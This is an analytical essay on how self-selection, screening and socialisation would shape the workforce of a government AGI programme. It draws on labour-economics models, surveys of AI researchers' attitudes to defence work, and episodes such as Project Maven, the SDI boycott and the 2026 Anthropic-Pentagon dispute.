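# Who would join a government AGI project, and how self-selection would shape its values, risk-taking and dissent

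## What a government AGI workforce would be, and why its composition matters

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people do. A state AGI programme is a project, run or directed by a government, to build such a system. Its staff may be officials, employees of a national laboratory or engineers at a contracted company. In the United States, private companies lead the field, and as of early December 2026 the federal government had announced no such programme. Several people have proposed one, but a government that started one could hire only researchers willing to work for it.

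Researchers who joined a government AGI project would probably differ from those who declined. Someone who thinks a rival state is close to building AGI first has more reason to join, and someone who objects to weapons work has a reason to stay away. The difference matters because managers' orders leave many research decisions to staff. Staff judge whether an odd test result justifies a week's delay, how hard to look for a flaw when the schedule has no room for one, and whether to put a worry in writing. Managers often learn of these choices only from the people who made them.

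The workforce's composition might not matter much, because officials would set the goals and could overrule the scientists, and a strong institution may reshape the people who join it. It would matter more if the programme relied on a few hundred specialists, because thirty who refused a task would be hard to replace. If AI systems took over most of the research, refusing to work would give staff less influence, although each of the few people supervising those systems would matter more.

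### The 2024 proposals

The best-known official proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress set up in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. In its November 2024 annual report, the commission urged Congress to fund a race to AGI modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. It recommended multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the defence supply system, for the goods an AI effort needs. The commission left open who would do the work.

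Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had been more specific five months earlier. In "The Project", a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the US government would be running some form of AGI effort by 2027 or 2028, because no start-up could protect such a system from foreign spies or be trusted to command it. He thought a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government, on terms close to defence contracting, was more likely than a government seizure of the laboratories. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. On that account, most of the workforce would already be employed by the companies when the government became involved.

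### What the US government has set up

The closest thing to a current policy is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in the military and intelligence agencies. President Trump signed it on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. It replaced a memorandum that President Biden signed in October 2024, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*.

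Trump's stated aim is "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries", which he plans to pursue mainly by buying commercial AI. Agencies are to get the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, and may develop AI themselves where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. Trump also ordered a roadmap for high-security computing facilities, which a government laboratory could one day use, and told agencies to use special hiring and pay powers to bring in technical staff. These measures are not a plan for an AGI programme, and the term AGI does not appear in the public text. Outsiders cannot be sure that this text is the whole policy, because Trump also called for a classified annex within 90 days.

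The Super Intelligence Force is a task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026. In September he had floated an "AI Force" and compared it to the Space Force, the military branch he created in his first term, but he offered few details about its mission or authority (Graham, 2026, *Trump wants an 'AI Force.' What would that actually look like?*). The task force's leaders are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the Office of Personnel Management. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump gave them the job of coordinating federal efforts so that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" (ABC News, 2026, *President Donald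 Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*).

"Super intelligence" here means AI in general. Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, explained that Trump has been trying to rename the technology and signed an order on 29 September telling agencies to stop using the older term. Stan also found that the Force had no statutory authority, budget or place in government, and that seems not to have changed. Without a budget, it can hardly hire researchers. Its first product is to be a report on AI's risks and opportunities, which its leaders have 120 days to deliver (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). The report would be due around the start of February 2027 if the 120 days began with the announcement.

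Other parts of the government do employ AI staff. Some join through US Tech Force, a two-year scheme that had brought about 500 engineers into various agencies by mid-November (Robles, 2026, *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*). The Pentagon has renamed its own AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and experts have urged it to tell the public as much about the renamed office as it did about the old one (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*).

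Nobody has surveyed the workforce of a state AGI programme or compared the people who joined one with those who turned it down. Any claim about how its staff would behave is therefore an inference from related cases: the economics of job choice, surveys of AI professionals, the history of the weapons laboratories, and recent federal hiring. Each is an imperfect guide. Survey respondents who say they would work for the government give up nothing by saying so. No private companies were competing for the physicists of the 1940s with offers of shares. An engineer who modernises an agency's software makes a much smaller commitment than one who helps build AGI in secret.

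### Three forms, and how much choice each leaves

If a government built AGI in its own laboratory, researchers who wanted to join would have to apply, leave their current jobs, usually pass a security investigation, and perhaps move house. How much they gave up would depend on their outside option, meaning the best job they could have instead. Self-selection, the sorting that results from people's own choices to apply, accept, stay or leave, should be strongest in this kind of project, because only a strong motive or a poor outside option would make the move worthwhile.

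When a company is placed under state direction, its staff have already joined for other reasons and must decide whether to leave. People with unvested shares, close colleagues or a visa tied to their employer will often stay in a job they would never have applied for. The workforce would look much like the company's existing one, without those who had the firmest objections and the best outside options, or anyone who failed a new security check. The state cannot simply order the rest to stay. The Defense Production Act, the main US law for steering private industry in an emergency, lets the president put government orders ahead of other customers' orders, but Congress exempted employment contracts from that power.

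Under this arrangement, executives make much of the choice for their employees. So far they have kept some freedom to refuse. When Trump asked technology companies to sign a one-page safety accord in the autumn of 2026, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined, Stan reported. The accord carries no penalties. A company that depends on government contracts has less freedom to refuse. In NSPM-11, Trump told the responsible officials to end contracts, where the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to switch off, degrade or materially change an AI system the government relies on without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule also covers subcontractors. Agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year where national security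 requires them, but must report each one in writing to two White House advisers within 30 days.

The order followed a dispute earlier in 2026 between Anthropic and the Pentagon over which military uses the company would allow. The order would probably affect a future workforce only indirectly, but the effect could be large, because the government would be selecting companies before individual researchers decided whether to take part. If a laboratory known for its caution lost its contracts, its researchers would never face the choice of staying or leaving, and the programme would draw on the staff of the remaining companies. Waivers could reduce this effect, since officials would have strong reason to grant one to a company whose models they needed.

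The lightest commitment is a reserve of outside experts whom the government calls on when needed. Trump gave Kupor, the director of the personnel office, 120 days, until about 3 October 2026, to begin work on an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of this kind. The instruction was only to "initiate efforts", so Kupor could meet the deadline without enrolling anyone. Trump also did not specify pay, clearance, how long a call-up lasts, or whether a member may refuse one. If members may refuse, a reserve gives them more choice than either a laboratory or a directed company would. A specialist could, for example, help to defend power stations against hackers but turn down a request about targeting. Members would keep their ordinary jobs, so a reserve could attract people who would never leave a private laboratory to work for the state. However, they would see the work one task at a time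 and have little say over its direction. A reserve could advise an AGI programme or check its safety tests, but it seems unlikely that one could build AGI.

A real programme might combine all of these, with company engineers training the models, officials running the secure sites, and reservists brought in to review.

### Self-selection, screening and socialisation

Self-selection is only one way a workforce can come to lean in some direction. Suppose nearly everyone in a state AGI programme thinks delay is more dangerous than haste. Self-selection could explain this if cautious researchers read the job advertisement and never applied. Screening, in which the employer sorts people through citizenship rules, security clearance or hiring decisions, could also explain it. An equally cautious researcher might apply and be rejected because she holds a foreign passport. A third possible explanation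 is socialisation, a change in people's values or beliefs after they join. A researcher who arrives with doubts might lose them over three years of classified briefings about a rival's progress.

The visitor could not tell these processes apart by questioning current staff. That would take records of what people believed before they joined, and some knowledge of the people who stayed away. The distinction matters in practice because a remedy for one process may not address another. Looser citizenship rules would not bring in researchers who would not apply anyway, and if briefings are changing people's minds, better job terms will not prevent that. The processes also affect each other. Someone who expects to fail a clearance investigation may never apply, so a screening rule can exclude people through self-selection, without any recorded rejection.

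NSPM-11 contains small examples of both screening and something close to socialisation. The government may help willing AI companies with "personnel vetting", which would extend state screening to private laboratories. Intelligence and defence leaders must also create an AI curriculum for national security staff. The curriculum is meant to teach staff to use the systems in line with official guidance, and they may also absorb some of the official outlook.

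### Draws, deterrents and kinds of recruit

A draw is a feature of a job that makes it more appealing to some people than to others, and a deterrent is one that puts some people off more than others. Both change the mix of people who join, whereas something everyone dislikes equally, such as a bad canteen, only makes hiring harder. Leaving money aside, a state AGI programme could offer service to the country, a part in beating a rival, access to secret information and very large computers, and a say in decisions about a dangerous technology. Some people would come for the technical problem alone. The deterrents include secrecy, which keeps researchers from publishing and from talking about their work at home; an investigation into their finances, drug use and foreign friends; a guarded site that may be far from their families; and slow procedures. Moral objections to weapons, to surveillance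 or to building AGI at all would keep others out, as would dislike of the government of the day or the disapproval of colleagues. Many of these features, such as the aim of lasting advantage over every adversary, will attract some researchers and repel others.

Four kinds of recruit follow from these motives. A security hawk joins mainly because they want their country to beat a rival, and will accept risk to do so. A patriot joins from a duty to serve the country, whatever their view of the race. A safety idealist joins mainly to make the programme more cautious, and might notice that Trump told agencies in NSPM-11 to prioritise research on keeping AI reliable and controllable. A less employable recruit joins because they have poor job options elsewhere. These types are simplified, and one person may fit two of them, such as a patriotic engineer who has just lost a job.

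Ranking the four by how much risk each would take, with the hawk at the top, would mix two things: risk belief and risk tolerance. Risk belief is how likely a person thinks a bad outcome is. Risk tolerance is how much danger the person will accept for a given gain. In the simplest model, a person who believes the chance of disaster is *p* goes ahead with a step whenever *p* is below some limit *t*. That limit expresses the person's tolerance, and it rises with the size of the expected gain and falls with the harm the person expects from a disaster.

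Suppose two researchers both vote to continue a training run. Anna puts the chance of disaster at 1 in 1,000 and would stop at 1 in 100. Ben puts it at 1 in 10 and would accept up to 1 in 5, because he thinks losing to a rival would be almost as bad as the disaster. A manager who saw only their votes would think they agreed. If a new test then persuaded both that the chance was 1 in 20, Anna would want to stop, while Ben would be more comfortable continuing than before.

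## How the choice to join sorts people

A researcher with an offer from a state AGI programme has to weigh it against the best other job she could have. In the simplest economic model of that choice, she joins if

pay + value of the mission − cost of the deterrents ≥ outside option.

Every term is in dollars a year, so she can add them up. The value of the mission is the largest pay cut she would accept to do this work instead of similar work elsewhere, and it is negative if she objects to the programme's purpose. The cost of a deterrent is the smallest amount of extra pay that would make up for it. The outside option includes the other job's salary and everything else she values about it, such as her colleagues there.

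*Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work* (Schneider, Brun and Weber, 2024) models the choice to take a job with a single deterrent, the job's immorality. A worker accepts if the wage, minus the cost of effort, minus *θ* × *I*, is at least as good as the outside option. *I* is how immoral people consider the job, which is the same for every applicant, and *θ* is how much a worker minds doing immoral work, which varies from person to person. At any given wage, the people with the lowest *θ* accept and the rest refuse. Secrecy, a remote site or a background investigation should sort people in the same way, because each is a fixed feature of the job that some people mind more than others.

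### Who minds secrecy

Suppose a government project pays $250,000 a year, and three researchers, Clara, Daniel and Eva, each have a company job worth $400,000 a year to them. Each would give up to $200,000 a year in pay for the mission. With no deterrents, the project is worth $450,000 a year to each of them, $50,000 more than their current job, so all three would join.

Now suppose the project forbids its staff to publish. Clara wants other scientists to see her results and would need an extra $80,000 a year to give that up. Daniel does not care about recognition, but he thinks outsiders should be able to check dangerous research, so he would also need an extra $80,000. Eva, who finds writing papers a chore, is the only one who joins.

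Secrecy can drive away researchers who want a reputation and researchers who would be the most likely to ask for an outside review. Its effect on the project depends on how common each group is in the field. If the first group is much larger, the project's attitude to risk may hardly change, but if the second is large, the project loses the people most likely to ask for a review. A manager could not tell which had happened by counting refusals alone.

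A deterrent also has less effect on people with strong reasons to join. Felix dislikes secrecy as much as Clara does, but he believes a rival state is close to AGI and values the mission at $350,000. Joining is still worth $120,000 to him on balance, so he joins. Each further deterrent tends to leave a staff that cares more about the mission, though its members may understand that mission quite differently.

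Scientists do vary this much in how they feel about publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing at virtually any price. Over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up for no extra pay. People who wanted recognition from their peers (roughly Clara's motive) or wanted to contribute to society (roughly Daniel's) wanted more money to give it up, and people who cared more about money wanted less.

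The same two economists asked 1,400 junior life scientists what salary they would need from firms that differed only in their publishing rules (Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*). Some seemed to see publishing as a burden, as Eva does, but abler scientists tended to ask for more money than others to give it up. A secretive employer can therefore pay less by hiring people who do not mind, but its staff may be less able. Both surveys concerned hypothetical salaries in ordinary industry, where a firm may hold back a paper but does not usually stop a scientist from telling her husband what she works on. Classified work would probably put off some people who accept commercial secrecy.

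Many AI researchers have already sorted themselves once, by choosing between academia and industry. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred industry had a weaker "taste for science" and cared more about salary and access to resources than those who preferred academia. If AI researchers are similar, a ban on publishing would deter company engineers less than professors, and access to a very large computer would attract them more.

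### Roy's hunters and fishermen

The economist A. D. Roy published the classic account of self-selection in 1951. He imagined workers who each had some skill at both hunting and fishing but could do only one, and who chose whichever would earn them more. Hotz (2011) explains in *The Roy Model of Self-Selection* that comparing the average earnings of hunters and fishermen does not show what a fisherman would earn by switching, because the hunters chose hunting for their skill at it.

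Whether the people who switch are the better or the worse workers depends on how widely pay varies within each occupation and how closely the two skills go together. Hotz illustrates this with a 1987 model by the economist George Borjas, who applied Roy's idea to migration between countries. The same mathematics fits a move from a private laboratory to a government one. Suppose the average researcher would earn the same in both places, but government pay has half the spread. If people chose on pay alone, those who moved would have below-average private earnings, because the government would pay less than the private laboratory at the top of the scale and more at the bottom.

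They might still be good at the government's work. If government earnings have half the spread of private earnings, recruits are below average by the private market's standards, but they are above average by the government's as long as the correlation between what a person could earn in each place is below 0.5. Above 0.5, they are below average at both jobs. Hotz calls the case below 0.5 "refugee" sorting, since it also describes people who leave a country where prejudice or a planned economy holds down the reward for their skills. For example, a specialist in checking compliance with nuclear treaties might be worth little to an AI company but a great deal to a state programme.

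The workers in Roy's model consider only earnings. When people also weigh the mission and the deterrents, they sort by values as well as skills, and an employer can end up with staff who share an outlook without having asked about it.

### Compensating wage differences

If pay can make up for an unpleasant feature of a job, employers should have to pay more for jobs with that feature than for similar jobs without it. Economists call the extra pay a compensating wage difference. Schneider and colleagues recount an early example from 1776, in which Adam Smith argued that opera singers and dancers earned a great deal partly because the public looked down on their profession, which kept other people out of it.

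*The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets* presents the theory as a way of assigning workers to jobs, partly by taste. The people who mind a feature least take the jobs that have it, and the extra pay only has to be enough to attract the last person the employer needs. Suppose a thousand researchers could do the work and 300 of them do not mind secrecy. A programme that needs 200 people can hire from those 300 without paying extra for secrecy. One that needs 500 must also attract 200 people who do mind, and if it pays everyone on the same scale, the 300 who do not mind get the extra pay too.

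A secret programme that filled its posts at ordinary salaries might have found only the researchers who accept secrecy, so its hiring would not show that researchers in general accept it. A small programme could therefore look easy to staff even if its staff differed a great deal from the field.

Economists have found the size of these wage differences hard to measure. Lavetti's *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets* (2023) calls the model one of the cornerstones of labour economics but describes persistent doubts about the estimates. One difficulty is that highly skilled workers can often get both better pay and better conditions, which makes pleasant jobs seem to pay more. Some researchers avoid this problem by asking people to choose between hypothetical jobs. Maestas, Mullen and colleagues did this with American workers in *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States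 and Implications* (2023) and checked the answers against real job choices. They found that working conditions mattered a good deal to people's choices, and that preferences differed between demographic groups and between high and low earners. Schneider and colleagues found some experimental support for the prediction about sorting. In their laboratory labour market, people who had lied more readily in a game took more of the dishonest jobs.

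### The arithmetic of selection

Even a weak link between willingness to join and some other trait can change a workforce a great deal if few people accept. Call a person's willingness the amount by which the left side of the joining rule exceeds the right side. It is positive for people who would join and negative for everyone else. Suppose that across the field it follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and measure it in standard deviations from the field's average. (About two-thirds of people lie within one standard deviation of the average.)

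If only the most willing share *p* accept, then everyone above some cutoff *z* joins, and their average willingness is

*φ*(*z*) / *p*,

where *φ*(*z*) is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff. Hotz gives the same expression under its usual name, the inverse Mills ratio. To see why it holds, note that the average is the sum of *w* × *φ*(*w*) over every level of willingness *w* above the cutoff, divided by *p*. The slope of the bell curve at *w* happens to be −*w* × *φ*(*w*), so that sum is simply the distance the curve falls between the cutoff and the far end of the tail, which is *φ*(*z*). If 5% accept, the cutoff is 1.645, the height there is 0.103, and dividing by 0.05 gives 2.06.

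Selection for willingness can also change the recruits' average on other traits, such as caution. Caution here means how readily a researcher would halt a risky piece of work, so it combines risk belief with risk tolerance. If caution has a correlation of *r* with willingness, and the two together follow a bell curve, the recruits' average caution differs from the field's by *r* times their average willingness.

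Nobody has measured *r* for a state AGI programme. The table uses an assumed value of −0.3, which would mean that cautious researchers tend to be less willing to join, with many exceptions.

| Share who accept | Average willingness of recruits | Change in average caution if *r* = −0.3 | Share of staff from the field's most cautious 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +0.35 | −0.10 | 3.7% |
| 20% | +1.40 | −0.42 | 1.6% |
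| 5% | +2.06 | −0.62 | 0.9% |
| 1% | +2.67 | −0.80 | 0.5% |

If 5% accept, those who join are on average about 0.6 standard deviations less cautious than the field as a whole. A programme of 300 people would have about three from the most cautious twentieth of the field and about 43 from the least cautious twentieth. A random draw would have given it fifteen from each.

About a quarter of the programme's staff would still be more cautious than the field's average, and staff views would vary almost as much as the field's, with a standard deviation 96% as large. A new recruit would probably meet plenty of colleagues who worried about safety. But the programme would be short of the most worried people, who might be the most likely to insist that a test be repeated.

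The 80% row is closer to what would happen if the government took charge of a company and most of the staff stayed. Average caution there falls by only a tenth of a standard deviation from that of the company's workforce before the change. If the company's staff were already less cautious than the field, they would remain so.

### Raising pay or removing a deterrent

Clara and Daniel each fall $30,000 short of joining. The project could raise everyone's pay by that amount, or let staff publish. Either would bring in both of them, but each would also attract different people. Greta does not mind secrecy and values the mission as the others do, but her company job is worth $480,000 to her, so she is also $30,000 short. Only the pay rise would bring her in. No likely government salary would attract a researcher who would need $500,000 a year to accept secrecy, but that researcher might join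 at once if the project dropped the secrecy rule.

Raising pay by $30,000 for 300 people would cost $9 million a year, and some of that would go to people like Eva who would have joined anyway. Letting staff publish would add nothing to the salary bill but might give results to a rival. It would therefore help to know why people object to the publication rule. A panel of outside reviewers with security clearances might satisfy Daniel with little risk of a leak, but it would do nothing for Clara.

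The two measures also have different effects on caution. Suppose, with invented figures, that willingness has a standard deviation of $100,000, and that each extra standard deviation of caution lowers it by $30,000 on average. That gives the *r* of −0.3 in the table. Suppose also that $20,000 of the $30,000 comes from cautious people's dislike of secrecy.

A general pay rise lowers the cutoff for joining, so more of the field accepts, but it does not change *r*. Raising acceptance from 5% to 20% would take about $80,000 more per person and would shrink the shortfall in average caution from 0.62 standard deviations to 0.42. Dropping the secrecy rule would remove most of the reason cautious people hold back. Provided the overall spread of willingness hardly changed, *r* would move to about −0.1, and the shortfall would fall to about 0.21 even if still only 5% accepted. Reducing the shortfall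 that far through pay alone would take about $180,000 more per person, enough to make 57% of the field willing to join.

The result of this comparison depends on the source of the $30,000. If cautious researchers stayed away because they thought nobody should build AGI, letting them publish would attract few of them, and a pay rise might attract more.

Even a bad canteen that everyone dislikes equally slightly affects who joins. Like a pay cut, it doesn't change *r*, but fewer people accept, and those who do are further from the field's average.

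### Where the model could mislead

The calculation depends on *r*, and even the sign of *r* is uncertain. If cautious researchers were especially keen to join because they wanted to make the programme safer, *r* might be +0.3. When 5% accepted, the staff would then be on average 0.62 standard deviations more cautious than the field, and the field's most cautious twentieth would make up about 14% of the staff. Risk belief and risk tolerance may also correlate differently with willingness to join. People who think AGI is very dangerous might want to join to prevent a disaster, while people who dislike taking chances might stay where they are.

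A single correlation can also fail to show a change in who joins. In bifurcated selection, people at both extremes of opinion join and those in the middle stay away. If the two groups balanced, *r* would be zero and average caution would not change, even though the programme's members would be sharply divided.

The bell curve is another assumption. Honore and Heckman (1990) showed in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model* that most of the main implications of Roy's model hold if differences in skill follow any "log concave" distribution, a family that includes the bell curve and other single-peaked curves without heavy tails. The general direction of the results therefore depends less on this assumption than the exact figures do. The 1% row is the least reliable because it depends on the shape of the curve's far end, where there are few people.

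The joining rule also assumes that the researcher already has an offer. In practice she must first decide whether to apply, and a long clearance process makes applying costly. If joining would be worth $50,000 a year to her for two years, but she has a one in five chance of getting through, the expected value of applying is $20,000. If she would lose $30,000 by putting off other offers while she waits, she will not apply.

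The number of posts matters too, because more people may be willing to join than can be hired. In a hypothetical field of 6,000 researchers, 1,200 are willing to join a programme with 300 posts. If managers drew names at random from the willing, the 20% row of the table would apply and average caution would fall by 0.42 standard deviations. If they took the 300 keenest, perhaps because enthusiasm does well in interviews, the 5% row would apply and average caution would fall by 0.62. They could also select for caution, since even with *r* at −0.3, the 1,200 would include about 19 of the field's 300 most cautious people. When there are more willing researchers than posts, the employer's screening determines much of what would otherwise be left to self-selection.

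Finally, the model assumes that each researcher decides alone, although many would ask what their friends were doing. *A Roy Model of Social Interactions* (Cicala, Fryer and Spenkuch, 2011) extended Roy's idea to people who sort themselves into peer groups, and found that the effect of placing a student among higher-achieving peers depends on where she stands in the range of ability. A team deciding whether to leave a company is in a different situation, but the value of a workplace also depends on who else works there.

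Suppose four colleagues would each need $40,000 more to join the programme alone, but each would value the job at $20,000 more for every one of the others who joined. Each is better off staying put if nobody else moves, but $20,000 better off joining if the other three do. The same four people, with the same opinions and the same offer, could therefore all join or all stay out, depending on whether one of them persuaded the rest.

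The outcome is also harder to predict when people decide in groups. If 300 recruits decided independently, chance would typically shift their average caution by about 0.06 standard deviations. If they came as thirty circles of ten friends who thought alike, the shift would be about 0.18. Two programmes with the same pay and rules could then differ noticeably because different well-liked researchers joined first.

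## Hawks, patriots and people who refuse defence work

Several research teams have asked how AI and software professionals feel about working for the military, and the answers are one guide to who would join a state AGI programme.

*"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"* (Aiken, Kagan and Page, 2020) surveyed people with AI skills at American companies. The report came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers from many countries who had published at one of the two leading machine-learning conferences. *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide over Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the research institute RAND, surveyed American software engineers.

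| Survey | Who answered | When | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Authors of papers at two machine-learning conferences | September–October 2019 | 524 | 17% |
| Aiken and colleagues | AI-skilled employees in six US cities | March–May 2020 | 160 | 4% |
| RAND | Engineers at large technology companies and defence contractors, and graduates of leading computer science departments | December 2020–April 2021 | 1,178 | 1.1% |

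(CSET later gave slightly different figures for its own survey, 164 replies and a response rate of 1.4%.)

The response rates are the main weakness. In Aiken and colleagues' survey, 24% of respondents felt negative about defence work. If people who disliked it were half as likely as everyone else to answer the emails, the true figure for the mailing list would be about 39%. If they were twice as likely to answer, perhaps because the subject made them angry, it would be about 14%. Aiken and colleagues tried leaving defence and national security out of the invitation, but the response rate hardly changed, so the topic may not have kept people away. Two Defense Department offices funded RAND's study, *Exploring the Civil-Military Divide*, according to a planning document for it. That could have put off some of the strongest objectors, if they knew about it.

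All three surveys also came before the release of ChatGPT and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, either of which could have changed how AI researchers feel about helping their country's armed forces.

### Opinions depended on the use

Among the 140 people who answered CSET's main question, 38% felt positive about working on an AI project funded by the Defense Department, 39% were neutral and 24% felt negative. Few held extreme views. The question was about working on a project, which most people could have done without changing employer, so the answers are better evidence about a company under state direction than about a new government laboratory.

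Aiken and colleagues also ran an experiment in which each of 118 people read about one of five imaginary Pentagon contracts. Of those who read about predicting extreme weather to help American disaster relief, 86% were willing to do the work, compared with 42% of those who read about augmented-reality headsets that would make American soldiers more effective in battle. Each group had only 19 to 27 people, so the percentages are rough, but the difference between humanitarian and battlefield work was statistically significant.

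The other two surveys fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues found that 58% of researchers strongly opposed others in their field working on lethal autonomous weapons, compared with 20% for surveillance tools for intelligence agencies and 6% for military logistics. In RAND's survey, 71% were uncomfortable with AI using lethal force unsupervised, but respondents were "overwhelmingly comfortable" with uses such as disaster relief and managing supplies, according to CSET, which compared RAND's results with its own. At least a third of engineers at three large software companies were uncomfortable with lethal uses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Study Finds No Unbridgeable Divide Between Pentagon, Silicon Valley Over Military Use of AI*.

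The same AGI system might forecast hurricanes and choose targets. A recruit could not know in advance which it would do more of, so she would have to decide whether she trusted the people in charge of it. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers working in the United States how much they trusted the US military to shape AI in the public interest. Their average was 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 1.56 for the American public in an earlier survey. Aiken and colleagues found that people who trusted the government more were more positive about defence projects. A state AGI programme would therefore probably attract people who trust the government more than most others in their field do.

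### What the willing and the unwilling objected to

When Aiken and colleagues asked people for the best reason to take on defence work, about 65% mentioned doing good, most often for the country, and 40% mentioned research and funding, with some naming both. From a fixed list of benefits, people most often chose interesting problems, followed by access to unusual resources such as data and computers. The most common reason for refusing was fear of causing harm, which 59% gave. Limits on research, such as restrictions on publishing, came next.

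People who liked the idea of defence work and people who disliked it were put off by different things. Those who disliked it overwhelmingly cited discomfort with how the Pentagon would use their work. Only 6% of them (one person in 17) cited security clearances, whereas many of those who liked the idea were bothered by clearances and poorly funded projects.

Faster clearances and bigger budgets would therefore mostly attract people who already liked the idea of working for the military. To recruit some of its critics, a government would need to limit how it used their work. Non-combat work would make 45% of those with a negative view more willing, compared with 25% of those with a positive one. A written promise of good conduct might help less. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in February 2020, and more than half of the people Aiken and colleagues surveyed said the principles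 made no difference to them.

People who had already worked on defence projects were more positive about them than people who had not, which could reflect either self-selection or socialisation.

### Protests and boycotts

In 2018, Google had an 18-month Pentagon contract for Project Maven, a programme to develop software that finds and classifies objects in images. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter telling the chief executive that Google should not be "in the business of war", and several resigned. Google then decided not to renew the contract and promised not to support the use of AI in weapons.

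Zhang and colleagues surveyed AI researchers the next year and found that 59% supported Google's decision and 9% opposed it. 31% said they would resign, or threaten to, if their own organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Real protests have been smaller. Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in 2018, so roughly 4% signed the letter and only a tiny share left. The comparison is not exact, since Maven was not an autonomous weapon, most of the staff were not AI researchers, and Google's retreat spared others from deciding whether to leave. But it is a reason to expect fewer resignations than the survey suggests.

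Companies do not always drop defence work when employees object. Some Microsoft employees asked the company to withdraw its bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud-computing project, but Microsoft went ahead and won the contract in October 2019.

The protest at Google changed which contractors worked on Maven but did not stop the project. Google's refusal did not last. In February 2025 it removed the promise about weapons from its published principles. By June 2026 the Pentagon was testing Google's models for use in classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

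Physicists had organised a much larger boycott in the 1980s. President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 to research defences, some of them based in space, against nuclear missiles. In 1985, physicists at Cornell University and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge not to seek or accept the programme's money. By mid-1986 about 6,500 scientists and graduate students had signed, including more than half the professors in the country's top twenty physics departments. The signatories thought the defences would not work as promised and that trying to build them was dangerous. They also worried that research at famous universities would make the programme look more credible to Congress.

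The pledge probably had little effect on who did the research. Its organisers campaigned mainly in universities, but most of the money went to defence contractors and the national weapons laboratories. Officials still received more proposals from universities than they could fund. Many signatories would never have applied for the money, so they gave up nothing by signing. The pledge may have had more effect on politics. Congress gave the programme less than Reagan asked for, although it had other reasons, including the cost.

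A large boycott of a state AGI programme could slow the work more, because its specialists would be harder to replace. If only a few refused, the programme would probably go ahead without the people who objected most.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the objection came from a company's leaders. The Pentagon was already using Anthropic's Claude models in classified systems, but the company refused to let it use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued about this by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who later became one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic – Pentagon emails reveal the real fight* that the emails, which a court released, show the two men disagreed about limits on use, not about whether the military should have access.

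In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut it out of military contracts, and Anthropic went to court. A federal judge struck the label down on 27 August (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge, Rita Lin, called the label retaliation for criticism, and the government planned to appeal (Stanciuc, 2026, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*).

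On 25 September an appeals court in Washington took the opposite view. Its judges found, by two votes to one, that the label was a reasonable response to Anthropic's refusal, and they rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling did not automatically overturn Lin's, because the Washington court does not hear appeals from San Francisco, where she sits. Anthropic said it might ask all the Washington court's judges to review the decision.

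Anthropic's two limits were close to what many people in the field had said they wanted. A majority of Zhang and colleagues' respondents strongly opposed work on autonomous weapons, and most of the engineers RAND surveyed were uncomfortable with AI killing people without human supervision. Opposition to surveillance work was weaker. The dispute is poor evidence that AI researchers refuse military work in general, since Anthropic was willing to do a good deal of it.

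By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, Tech Times reported. If the government excluded a company from an AGI programme in the same way, it would also lose researchers there who had no objection to the work. Anthropic said the label had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters. Executives at other companies now have a strong reason to accept terms that some of their researchers would reject.

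### Refusing when someone else will do the work

An objector who is easy to replace may achieve nothing by staying away, and might do more good by taking the job and doing it more carefully. Schneider and colleagues modelled the choice to take immoral work and tested whether people would act on this argument.

Schneider and colleagues first had students and a broader sample of Swiss residents rate how immoral they thought various industries were, then compared the ratings with what tens of thousands of Swiss workers earned between 2010 and 2016. They had expected people to rate industries such as weapons and tobacco as immoral. After adjusting for differences such as age, experience and management duties, they found that pay was 7.4% to 14.8% higher for each standard deviation of perceived immorality, depending on which industries they included and who did the rating. Other unpleasant features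 of those industries might account for some of the difference.

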